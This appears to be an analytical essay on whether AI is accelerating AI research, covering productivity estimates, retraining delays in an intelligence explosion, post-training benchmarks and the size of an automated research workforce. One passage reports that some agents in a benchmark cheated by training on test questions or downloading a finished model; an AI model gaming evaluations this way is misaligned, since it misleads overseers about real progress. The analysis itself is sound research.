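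Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was 4 times as much, but the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

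There are good reasons to discount that answer. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR runs surveys too, which METR (2026) calls useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

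Controlled trials should settle how much AI speeds up work, but they have become hard to run because they require developers to do some tasks without AI, and many now refuse. METR reported in a February 2026 update that 30% to 50% of the developers in its study held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI presumably helps most on those tasks, so the trial probably underestimates the speedup, whereas estimates from self-reports are probably too high.

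### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if the staff were right that AI made them four times as productive, progress would not be four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt gave the reasons in April 2026 in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

"Four times as productive" can mean several things. The strongest meaning, which Greenblatt uses and calls serial labour acceleration, is that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. A weaker meaning is that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which helps much less because people get in each other's way. A third meaning is that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. This is weaker still because people with a fast assistant take on tasks they would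 otherwise have skipped as not worth the trouble.

Researchers also need to test their ideas, and AI does not by itself give them more chips to do it with. Greenblatt's rough formula for this is

pace of software progress = (labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

where every quantity is a multiple of its earlier value. If labour speeds up fourfold and experiment compute stays the same, software progress becomes a little over twice as fast. Software is only part of AI progress, too. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of it to software and a third to larger training runs, which AI labour does not speed up. A fourfold gain in labour therefore makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling it takes a gain of about 5.3 times.

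Greenblatt did not believe the staff's figure. In April, his best guess was a labour acceleration of about 1.55, though he said he had low confidence in it. If he had learned that the true figure was 4, he would have moved his forecasts for the automation of AI research forward by years.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, got a higher estimate in July 2026 by starting from the increase in code output instead of the survey. His note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, is a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, and that research output is the product of coding and everything else, each raised to the power of its share of the time. If code output rises eightfold and nothing else improves, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

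Kwa finds that the estimated research speed-up hardly changes if code and the rest of research are complements, meaning that more code is of little use without more ideas. In that case, researchers would have moved their time to thinking, and code output could have risen eightfold only if AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast. That would have freed so many hours that research still ended up about 2.75 times as productive. If code could easily replace other work, researchers would have spent nearly all their time on it and needed a much smaller speed-up per hour. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is where the paper's title comes from.

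The calculation assumes that each new line of code is worth as much as an old one. If AI mainly speeds up unimportant code, Kwa's estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also writes longer code. In METR's earlier trial, developers with AI added about 1.8 times as many lines for comparable work, though the data come from only ten people. Correcting for this cuts the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the gain in research to about 2. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate but unnecessary chart of a project. Taking all this into account, Kwa settles on about 2.5.

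The table puts these figures through Greenblatt's formula, with experiment compute held constant.

| Labour speed-up | Basis | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Best guess by Redwood Research, April 2026 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Estimate by Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Median in Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | What a doubling would need | 2.5 | 2.0 |

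Greenblatt and Kwa disagree mainly about how much the extra code was worth. The dates explain little of the disagreement, since code output had already reached 5.8 times its old level in the first quarter, which Kwa's simplest formula converts to 2.4. After the conversion, though, the gap between them narrows to 1.2 versus 1.4. The exponents matter at least as much, and Greenblatt is unsure of those too. With an exponent of 0.3 on labour, even the staff's fourfold gain makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, while an exponent of 0.7 makes it 2.1 times as fast.

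Of the estimates from the spring and early summer, only the staff's own come near the doubling that METR found in the autumn. The others may be lower partly because the models improved in between. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that Anthropic's own estimate had reached at least 1.5 by late September.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She estimates that software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy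 ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times to account for the harder work. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about 12 times from internal models.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. By Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold labour gain would make overall progress almost three times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. Such staff reports have also been too high before, and Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute did not grow faster than it used to.

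Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that experiment compute probably also rose above its earlier trend, because a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more chips for testing them. METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because it covers the runs that produce models and not the experiments that come before them. If labour and experiment compute both rise to 2.5 times their earlier trend, Greenblatt's formula gives a 2.5-fold rise in software progress, which doubles the overall pace. Researchers then need to be only 2.5 times as fast, which is Kwa's estimate, instead of 5 or 10 times. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

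Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the argument would fail if the company had no chips to spare. Money to buy chips was certainly available. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A software intelligence explosion has to run without additional chips, so any part of today's speed-up that came from buying them is not evidence of how fast such an explosion would go.

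### Growing help or a one-off gain

If everything else in the models holds, a faster start shortens the timetable considerably. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling and get 17 months for a tenfold rise in the pace. If the 4.5 months describes software progress before AI helped much, and software now improves 2.5 times as fast, the 17 months becomes about 7. If software improves 1.6 times as fast, which corresponds to the lower pace multiple of 1.4, it becomes 10 or 11. These estimates still begin at full automation, which Anthropic has not reached.

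The doubling may or may not be the start of that process. A feedback loop would produce such a doubling, and Cotra warns in a subtitle that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a runaway loop has to keep raising the pace. In the illustration from Chan and colleagues, the pace doubles in nine and a half months and then doubles again in under five. A loop in which people still do part of the work would be slower, but the pace would still have to keep rising. METR's estimate compares two average rates, so it shows that the pace rose but not whether it is still rising.

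Several one-off gains would have produced the same pattern so far. Coding is the most obvious example, because once AI writes nearly all of a company's code, the company can't automate it again. Further gains have to come from cheaper or better code and from the rest of research. Kwa's analysis does suggest that the rest of research is not a rigid bottleneck. If it were, and coding had taken half of people's time, code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. This reasoning is weaker if the extra code is less useful than the earlier code.

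Another possible explanation, which Matheus Popst raises in a comment on the Alignment Forum, is that companies have been expanding methods that are expensive to scale but started from a very low base, so growth is fast at first and has to slow later. Popst points out that the pace of progress on the Epoch index also nearly doubled in 2024, long before AI could have been speeding up researchers, so the pace can evidently double without any feedback loop. But METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and already includes at least part of that rise, so the new doubling comes on top of it.

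One unusually strong model could also account for much of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a sudden jump at Mythos. A jump alone did not fit, as METR had also found, but a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. On that reading, the acceleration is real and lasting but smaller than METR's headline figure.

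Anthropic thinks the trends it measures are unlikely to flatten, since none has so far. It says they could flatten if more compute and data don't produce good research judgement, or if chips and electricity run short. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is probably the most valuable part of the assessment for judging whether AI's speedup of AI research is a self-reinforcing loop or a one-off gain.

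If AI's help stopped growing, the doubled pace of progress would not last. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so a workforce with a fixed boost from AI would gradually fall back towards the old rate. Cotra makes the related point that labour has to grow faster than before just to keep the pace doubled. If the pace stayed doubled for several years without unusual growth in compute, that would therefore be a sign that AI's contribution was still increasing.

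More time on the same graph would help distinguish a one-off gain from a loop. Epoch AI has compared several shapes of trend on measures of AI capability, including a constant rate, a single break between two constant rates, and curves that steepen continuously. A one-off gain should look like a break or a step, and a loop like a curve that keeps steepening, but one year with a handful of models is too little to tell them apart. The tests also need to be hard enough to measure further gains, and the best models are nearing their limit. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests can measure. By November, METR had put the problem in the title of a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

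Companies could separate the causes with records they already keep. The most useful record would be the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability, measured each quarter alongside experiment compute and headcount. If the training compute needed keeps falling faster while experiment compute stays on its old trend, AI labour is the likely reason. The dates when staff first get each new model, which only the company knows, would also help. If AI models are speeding up the research that produces their successors, the pace should rise again some months after each date.

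Controlled trials could include developers who refuse to work without AI if they compared two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. A company could randomly assign some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same compute for experiments. The comparison would show whether each generation of AI adds more to research than the last, which a feedback loop depends on. Kwa would also like companies to record how researchers divide their time and to adjust measures of code output for quality.

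Evidence from other companies would show whether Anthropic is unusual. OpenAI published an account of its own research, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, in September 2026. An outside assessment there with the same index and baseline would help to explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes everyone. People with no access to any company can look for effects in public records, which lag behind what happens inside the companies but cannot be redacted. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have examined records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have raised the rate of discovery.

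## Whether AI can improve without training a new model from scratch

An AI system that discovers a better way to train models does not improve until the company uses the discovery to train a new model, which takes three months or more. The company can keep collecting ideas during that time, but a gain that needs a new training run cannot compound until the run ends.

Having to train each new model from scratch would naturally slow a software intelligence explosion. A company could get around this delay through post-training or, as Chan and colleagues suggest, through more efficient methods that reach a given level of ability with less training. They have no direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow progress, and they think it is unclear how much either approach could help.

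### How much retraining would slow an explosion

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, estimates the delay from retraining in two ways, with very different results.

The theoretical estimate treats AI development as two steps, improving the software and then training a model with it. To double the overall pace, a company has to do both in half the time. Davidson's best guess is that software must double about five times before the AI researchers can improve it twice as fast, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Those doublings halve the research step. Halving the training step takes one more, because the company has to use that efficiency gain to train an equally smart model in half the time rather than a smarter model in the same time. The pace then doubles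 after every six software doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Retraining from scratch adds one software doubling to the number needed to double the pace of progress. The addition is the same however fast the acceleration is, so it matters most in the fastest scenarios. If one software doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the number to two. In the 17-month illustration from Chan and colleagues, retraining raises the number from about 2.6 to 3.6, which stretches the 17 months to about 23.

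Davidson notes that the steps would overlap, because researchers keep working while a model trains. But the estimate assumes that companies can keep shortening their training runs. If too much of the training has to happen in sequence, retraining could slow an explosion much more than estimated.

The other estimate is a toy model in a spreadsheet. It begins with a system that has just automated AI research after a 100-day training run. Software is improving about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. Without retraining, every improvement takes effect at once. With retraining, half the compute goes to research and half to training the AI further. These are the times until software quality becomes infinite, which serves as a marker for the end of the acceleration:

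| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

If training runs take 100 days, retraining makes the intelligence explosion take about three times as long, rather than 20% longer. The explosion takes well under ten months only in the most extreme setting. It takes more than two years in the setting closest to Davidson's best guess of five doublings.

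Part of the slowdown comes from splitting the compute, which halves the speed of research. The rest comes from the amount of training already in the model. After 60 days, better methods make each hour of training worth four times as much as at the start, but the model's total training has grown by only 60%, because those 60 days used half the chips, while the original run used all of them for 100 days. If the first run lasts 30 days, the slowdown falls to a factor of about two in the milder settings, which is what splitting the compute would cause by itself. Davidson assumes an even split, but a company in a hurry might choose another.

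The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about what happens before full automation. In the toy model, automation arrives suddenly, so research becomes ten times faster while training runs are still their original length. In the theoretical estimate, the company halves the length of its training runs each time the pace of progress doubles, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days by the time progress was ten times as fast.

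The case for a very short window is strongest if full automation arrives abruptly, but companies would then still be using long training runs, so retraining would slow the explosion the most. If automation arrives gradually, retraining would slow the explosion less, but people would have had longer to see it coming.

### Whether training runs will get shorter

So far, companies have been making their training runs longer. Epoch AI estimated in July 2025, from data on 38 leading language models, that training time had grown about 40% a year since 2020. Longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

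The useful length of a training run is limited, because a very long run loses out to one that starts later with better chips and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI later estimated 8.6 months, with a range of about 6 to 14. Companies would reach that limit around 2027 if runs kept lengthening at the rate they were then.

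A formula reproduces the 8.6 months. If a company delays a run by a month, it can use better methods throughout, but it has a month less to train before a given release date. The longest run worth starting lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of software and hardware. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and 1/g about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

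The limit therefore falls as progress speeds up. In Davidson's toy model, software initially doubles every month, and the formula then gives a limit of about six weeks. A company at that pace would have little reason to start a 100-day run, since its methods would be badly out of date by the end. Shortening a run from 100 days to 30 uses up about 1.7 doublings of training efficiency. That is less than two months of progress at the toy model's pace, but eight months or more at today's pace.

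The trend towards longer training runs is weak evidence that runs would stay long during an explosion. But it suggests that companies have not been shortening their runs in advance, which Davidson's theoretical estimate requires them to do. The toy model is probably the better guide to the first few months after abrupt automation, and the theoretical estimate is probably the better guide to what comes later.

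### What the length of the loop does to growth

Ord asks more generally how the generation time affects any feedback loop in AI research. Capability rises in steps that each take one generation time, although the usual growth equations treat improvement as continuous.

Suppose that each turn of the loop takes 30 days and adds the square of the current capability. Under a continuous equation of this form, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. In 30-day steps, capability still grows enormously, from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in four months, but it never becomes infinite, because a year has only about twelve turns and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the length of a turn varies but never falls below some minimum.

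To reach infinity by a finite date, the loop would have to repeat infinitely many times before then, which is possible only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Ord's example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the twice-as-fast AI needs one year for the next, then half a year, and so on, for a total of four years.

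Each turn can be shorter than the last without infinitely many turns fitting into a finite time. Suppose the first turn takes 100 days, the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on. Ten turns take 293 days, a thousand take 749, and the total grows without limit. Ord calls the requirement that the lengths have a finite sum the Zeno condition, because infinitely many steps then fit into a finite time.

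The other requirement is that the gains don't shrink so fast that their total has a limit. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time exactly when both conditions hold, and that far exceeding one cannot make up for failing the other. A loop that adds the same small amount each turn reaches infinity in finite time if its turns shorten fast enough, while even gigantic gains are insufficient without that shortening.

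Measurements of AI progress usually cannot distinguish a short loop with small gains from a longer loop with larger gains. A loop that doubles capability every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months. If the gains per turn grow quickly, the doubling time can shrink towards zero even though each turn takes as long as before.

Ord considers growth to infinity much harder to achieve than the standard equations imply, because it is hard to imagine the time needed to train or test a new model shrinking towards zero. But the argument for a short window doesn't require infinite growth. If each 30-day loop doubles capability, a tenfold gain takes about 100 days and a thousandfold gain about 300, even though the loops never get faster. Ord concedes that if AI simply made research ten times as fast, people would face a decade of ordinary progress every year.

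A minimum loop time limits what can happen in a window of weeks. If the shortest possible loop takes 30 days, three weeks is too short to complete one, so at most one new generation of AI could arrive in that time, although it might be a very large improvement on the last.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time is about as short as it can get, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it nears a ceiling, which could come from the current type of algorithm or the available training data rather than the limit of intelligence itself.

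The growth rate rises only while the generation time is falling. Once that time stops falling, someone tracking the growth rate would see it level off and might think the danger had passed, although AI would be improving at its fastest.

### Improvements that need no full training run

The generation time, or how long one round of improvement takes, depends on what the AI is improving. Ord's examples for software range from months for better methods of main training to seconds for a better scaffold, which is the program around a model. The premise that AI can improve without retraining relies on the short rounds.

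In 2023, Davidson and three colleagues surveyed improvements that developers had made to models after their main training. Most of these raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training run. If software improves threefold a year, a fivefold gain equals about a year and a half of progress. But different methods helped with different tasks, so the gains did not simply multiply.

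Fine-tuning now has the best measurements. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a small model that had been pretrained but not post-trained, and asked them to raise its score on one test. The agents had ten hours, one high-end chip and internet access, but no starting code or data. The study used four such models and seven tests, from competition mathematics to health advice. Before the agents worked on them, the models averaged 7.5%, while the versions that their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%.

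In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 39.0% on the same benchmark for a team of agents running on the model GLM-5.2. In eight months, the best result had gone from closing 36% of the gap to closing 72%.

Those percentages overstate what the agents achieved, because part of the gap is easy to close. The untrained models scored worse than random guessing on some tests, mostly because they did not answer in the right format. Showing them a few worked examples raised their average to 18.1% without any training. The agents also trained models for one test at a time, whereas the official versions have to perform well on many tasks. On function calling, which means writing correct instructions to other software, an agent brought one of Google's small models to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

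In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 improved an existing model in nine hours and twenty minutes for less than $5, excluding the cost of the chip. The model initially solved none of 20 sample programming problems. Claude's first attempt at training used about 200,000 examples and hit a time limit after several hours. It then cut the number to 20,000, fixed an error in the testing software, trained again with 30,000 and finished at 37%.

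Gains also run out quickly on easy targets such as function calling, where several agents now score above 90%. In competition mathematics, *TrainExplorer* reached only 11%, compared with 29% for the official versions. Some agents in the March tests raised their scores by cheating, for example by training on the test questions or downloading the developer's finished model. Rank and colleagues gave such runs the untrained model's score, but a company that let its agents work unsupervised might mistake this cheating for real progress.

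None of this closes the feedback loop, because the agents were improving small models, not themselves. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) comes closer. It describes a large supply of post-training practice tasks from which a model can learn to do that work better.

Scaffolds are even quicker to change, though it can take much longer to find out whether a change helped. One example is *TrainExplorer*, which consists of a few pages of instructions and some bookkeeping. Its agents choose possible strategies from a library of more than 300 papers, then change one part of the training process at a time so that they can tell what worked. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary scaffold, and 39.0% in TrainExplorer. This put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 36.2% in OpenAI's own scaffold, so a better scaffold can help as much as a newer model.

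But nearly half of the 7.3-point gain came from function calling. People also designed the scaffold and chose the papers, so the result shows that scaffolds matter, but not that an AI can keep improving its own. Other comparisons are mixed. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max did more than twice as well in OpenAI's scaffold as in an open-source alternative, while Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in Anthropic's scaffold and the open-source one. Ord expects that an AI that keeps redesigning its own scaffold without changing the underlying model will make some improvements and then stall.

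Software that makes inference cheaper also takes effect almost at once, because a company only has to install it on its existing chips. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the task. If software alone kept up those rates, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold in eight months to two years.

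Software alone probably would not produce the whole fall in running costs, since cheaper hardware accounts for some of it. Developers achieve much of the rest by training smaller models to match older, larger ones, which takes a new, though shorter, training run. Methods that need no training reach their limits sooner. For example, storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts memory use by at most a factor of four, and developers can't repeat that many times.

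Reinforcement learning can add abilities that the other routes cannot, and it has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, but it is becoming slow and expensive. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern post-training as a process of many rounds and compares its rising resource requirements to those of main training in early 2023. OpenAI's 2024 results for o1, an early reasoning model, showed that accuracy on competition mathematics rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, but each equal gain took several times as much compute as the one before. A company that relies on this route may therefore still need a long training run.

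It also works best where a computer can check the answer, and Ord suspects that progress may stall where a computer can't. AI research is a fairly favourable case because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an agent can make a change, run the experiment and see whether the model improved. Deciding which experiments are worth running is much harder to score.

Leading companies still do main training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's most advanced model at the time, credited years of work on pre-training (another name for the main run) and reinforcement learning. The announcement doesn't show how much each contributed, but OpenAI evidently still thought new main runs were worth paying for.

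Continual learning would do the most to reduce the delay from training new models. A system capable of it would keep learning from its work, as people do, so using the model would also train it. Each round of improvement could then take a day or less. There is much less to measure for continual learning than for the other routes. Ord lists it among the abilities that today's systems may lack even if they become perfectly reliable at current benchmark tasks. A familiar obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones.

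Even successful continual learning might not remove the delay. In Davidson's toy model, the AI trains continuously and never waits for a run to finish, yet the explosion still takes about three times as long. New learning has to be large compared with everything the AI has learned before, unless it learns far more from each hour of experience than it did from its original training.

### Whether the fast loops add up

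Ord doubts the fast loops mainly because each improves only a small part of the system. Suppose an AI redesigns its scaffold every week and gains 20% the first time, 10% the second, 5% the third and so on. It is 42% better after a month but never more than about 46% better. A new base model might offer another 46%. These gains make every generation better than it would have been, but they don't by themselves make the steps between generations larger.

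Davidson replies that the toy model leaves out cheaper inference and post-training, and that large enough gains there could allow a very fast explosion without training a new model from scratch. This is hard to dismiss because the gains would have to be large, but not endless. Suppose automated researchers found two separate improvements, each worth a fivefold increase in training compute. If the gains fully multiplied, they would equal about three years of software progress at the recent rate. Even if both loops then stalled, the world would still have had that progress in perhaps a few months.

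But such large gains would probably not still be available. Companies already spend heavily on post-training and scaffolds, and AI already helps with both, so the easiest improvements will probably be gone. Scores on *PostTrainBench* rose quickly partly because the agents started far behind what human teams had already achieved. There is no comparable evidence that AI can find several years' worth of new improvements to a model that a leading company has already tuned as well as it can.

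Shorter training runs seem a more dependable way to keep an explosion going. Each run improves the whole system, and the incentive to shorten runs grows as progress speeds up. But this route is slow. Even with 30-day runs, the middle setting of Davidson's toy model takes ten months.

Forethought expects a company trying to speed up its progress to use the fastest loops first and turn to slower ones as those run out. If so, the early gains could arrive in a burst, followed by larger steps at intervals set by the length of a training run. Outsiders would have the least time to prepare for the burst, but if they missed it, they might still have a month or more before the next generation of models.

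Companies know how long that interval would be, but outsiders mostly don't. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for main training and for reinforcement learning. If those runs shortened from months to weeks, training time would limit the speed of AI progress less, regardless of benchmark scores at the time.

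## Whether millions of AI copies would speed up research

A company that wants more human researchers has to find, hire and train them. Once an AI system can do the same work, the company only has to run more copies of it. The company already has the chips in its data centres, where it uses them to run AI for customers, and could switch them to research as soon as its managers decided to. Proponents of a short window therefore expect the research workforce to grow suddenly rather than gradually.

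### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce with a single division. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing one by the other gives

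10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. A day of research might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so they give a range of 2 to 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 analysis by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla. They estimated the supply of tokens in two ways. First, OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference, enough for GPT-5 to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. Together with use by outside programmers, that implied about 20 trillion tokens a day. The two estimates agree fairly well, and they settled on 19 trillion a day.

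Converting tokens into workers is much less certain. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's chips equivalent to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined these methods and estimated a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000, which is still ten times the combined staff of the leading AI companies.

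The 7 million AI workers could do only tasks that AI could already do in 2025. To estimate the number of expert researchers, Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. The whole estimate depends on this assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A system that can do all of a researcher's job might be a larger model that uses more compute per token, and it might need to think for longer about each step. If each token took ten times as much compute and each day's work took ten times as many tokens, the 20 million would fall to 200,000, which is still far more than the thousands of researchers a leading company employs. If both increases were a hundredfold, the company could run only 2,000 and would not suddenly gain a huge workforce.

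The benchmark's token count has a similar weakness, because it measures how much the models wrote in the time allowed, not how much they would have to write to match an expert. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the workforce would still be very large. The jump would disappear only if the estimate were thousands of times too high. Even then the delay might be short, because the cost of running a model of given ability has been falling quickly, and the workforce would build up over a year or more instead of appearing at once.

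A company might also be unwilling to take so many chips away from paying customers. In the 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that compute is too scarce at the leading laboratories for them to give billions of dollars' worth of it to "AI researchers in the datacenter". He expected most of it to go to fairly safe improvements to the next model. If extra research compute brought extremely rapid progress, companies would already be giving customers much lower priority.

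Companies appear to be moving in that direction. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They think the share of spending is probably still low, so the growth must have started from almost nothing. But a company would not need to divert all its inference compute, since on the central estimate a tenth of OpenAI's would run 2 million researchers.

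### Duplicated work and work that has to wait

If two teams at a company independently discover the same training method, the company gains only one method. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, and the exponent λ in the growth equation accounts for it. But the equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. The article, which summarises a longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and probably repeat this several times to produce a better robot.

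Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the model. Effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If a company has enough chips to run 20 million AI researchers but its tools allow only 100,000 to work usefully at once, the other 19.9 million add nothing until somebody builds better tools, which itself takes research.

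The limit on how much extra copies can speed up research comes partly from experiments. A training run consists of computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run. The rest of the limit comes from coordination. A million copies need a million different plans, and they have to learn from one another's results quickly enough to change those plans.

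A new copy of an AI researcher starts with everything the others know and needs no training, and copies can share code and experimental records directly. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. But copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI teams are currently much less varied than human ones, though companies may eventually be able to make them more varied.

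How much this matters for an explosion depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual calculations hold.
- If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

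Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to an explosion, but that we cannot predict when from past growth rates. The ceiling seems most likely to matter in the abrupt scenario, where the workforce appears overnight and nobody has had time to build the tools for coordinating it. If the number of AI researchers grows over several years, companies can improve their tools along the way.

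There is almost no data on how many AI agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show when additional agents start to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point.

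### Whether a shortage of experiments would hold research back

The main objection to the claim that millions of AI copies would speed up research is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests involve training models. Twenty million copies would have to share the chips that a few thousand people use for experiments now. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for the final training runs of its models.

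The company could also use its inference chips for experiments, but that would not help much. Epoch AI estimated that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. Labour could grow 10,000-fold almost at once, but moving all the inference compute to training and experiments would make the compute for them only 1.8 times as large. It would also leave no chips to run the AI researchers.

Whether this matters depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute fairly easily. If it is below 1, the two work more like cake mix and ovens, and having more of one soon stops helping. When labour and compute have equal weight, the standard formula is

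research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and both inputs start at 1. The table shows how much research effort rises if compute stays fixed. A 10,000-fold rise in labour is roughly what a company would get by going from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI ones.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour up 100-fold | Labour up 10,000-fold | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
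| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 5-fold | 11-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35-fold | 3,200-fold | no limit |

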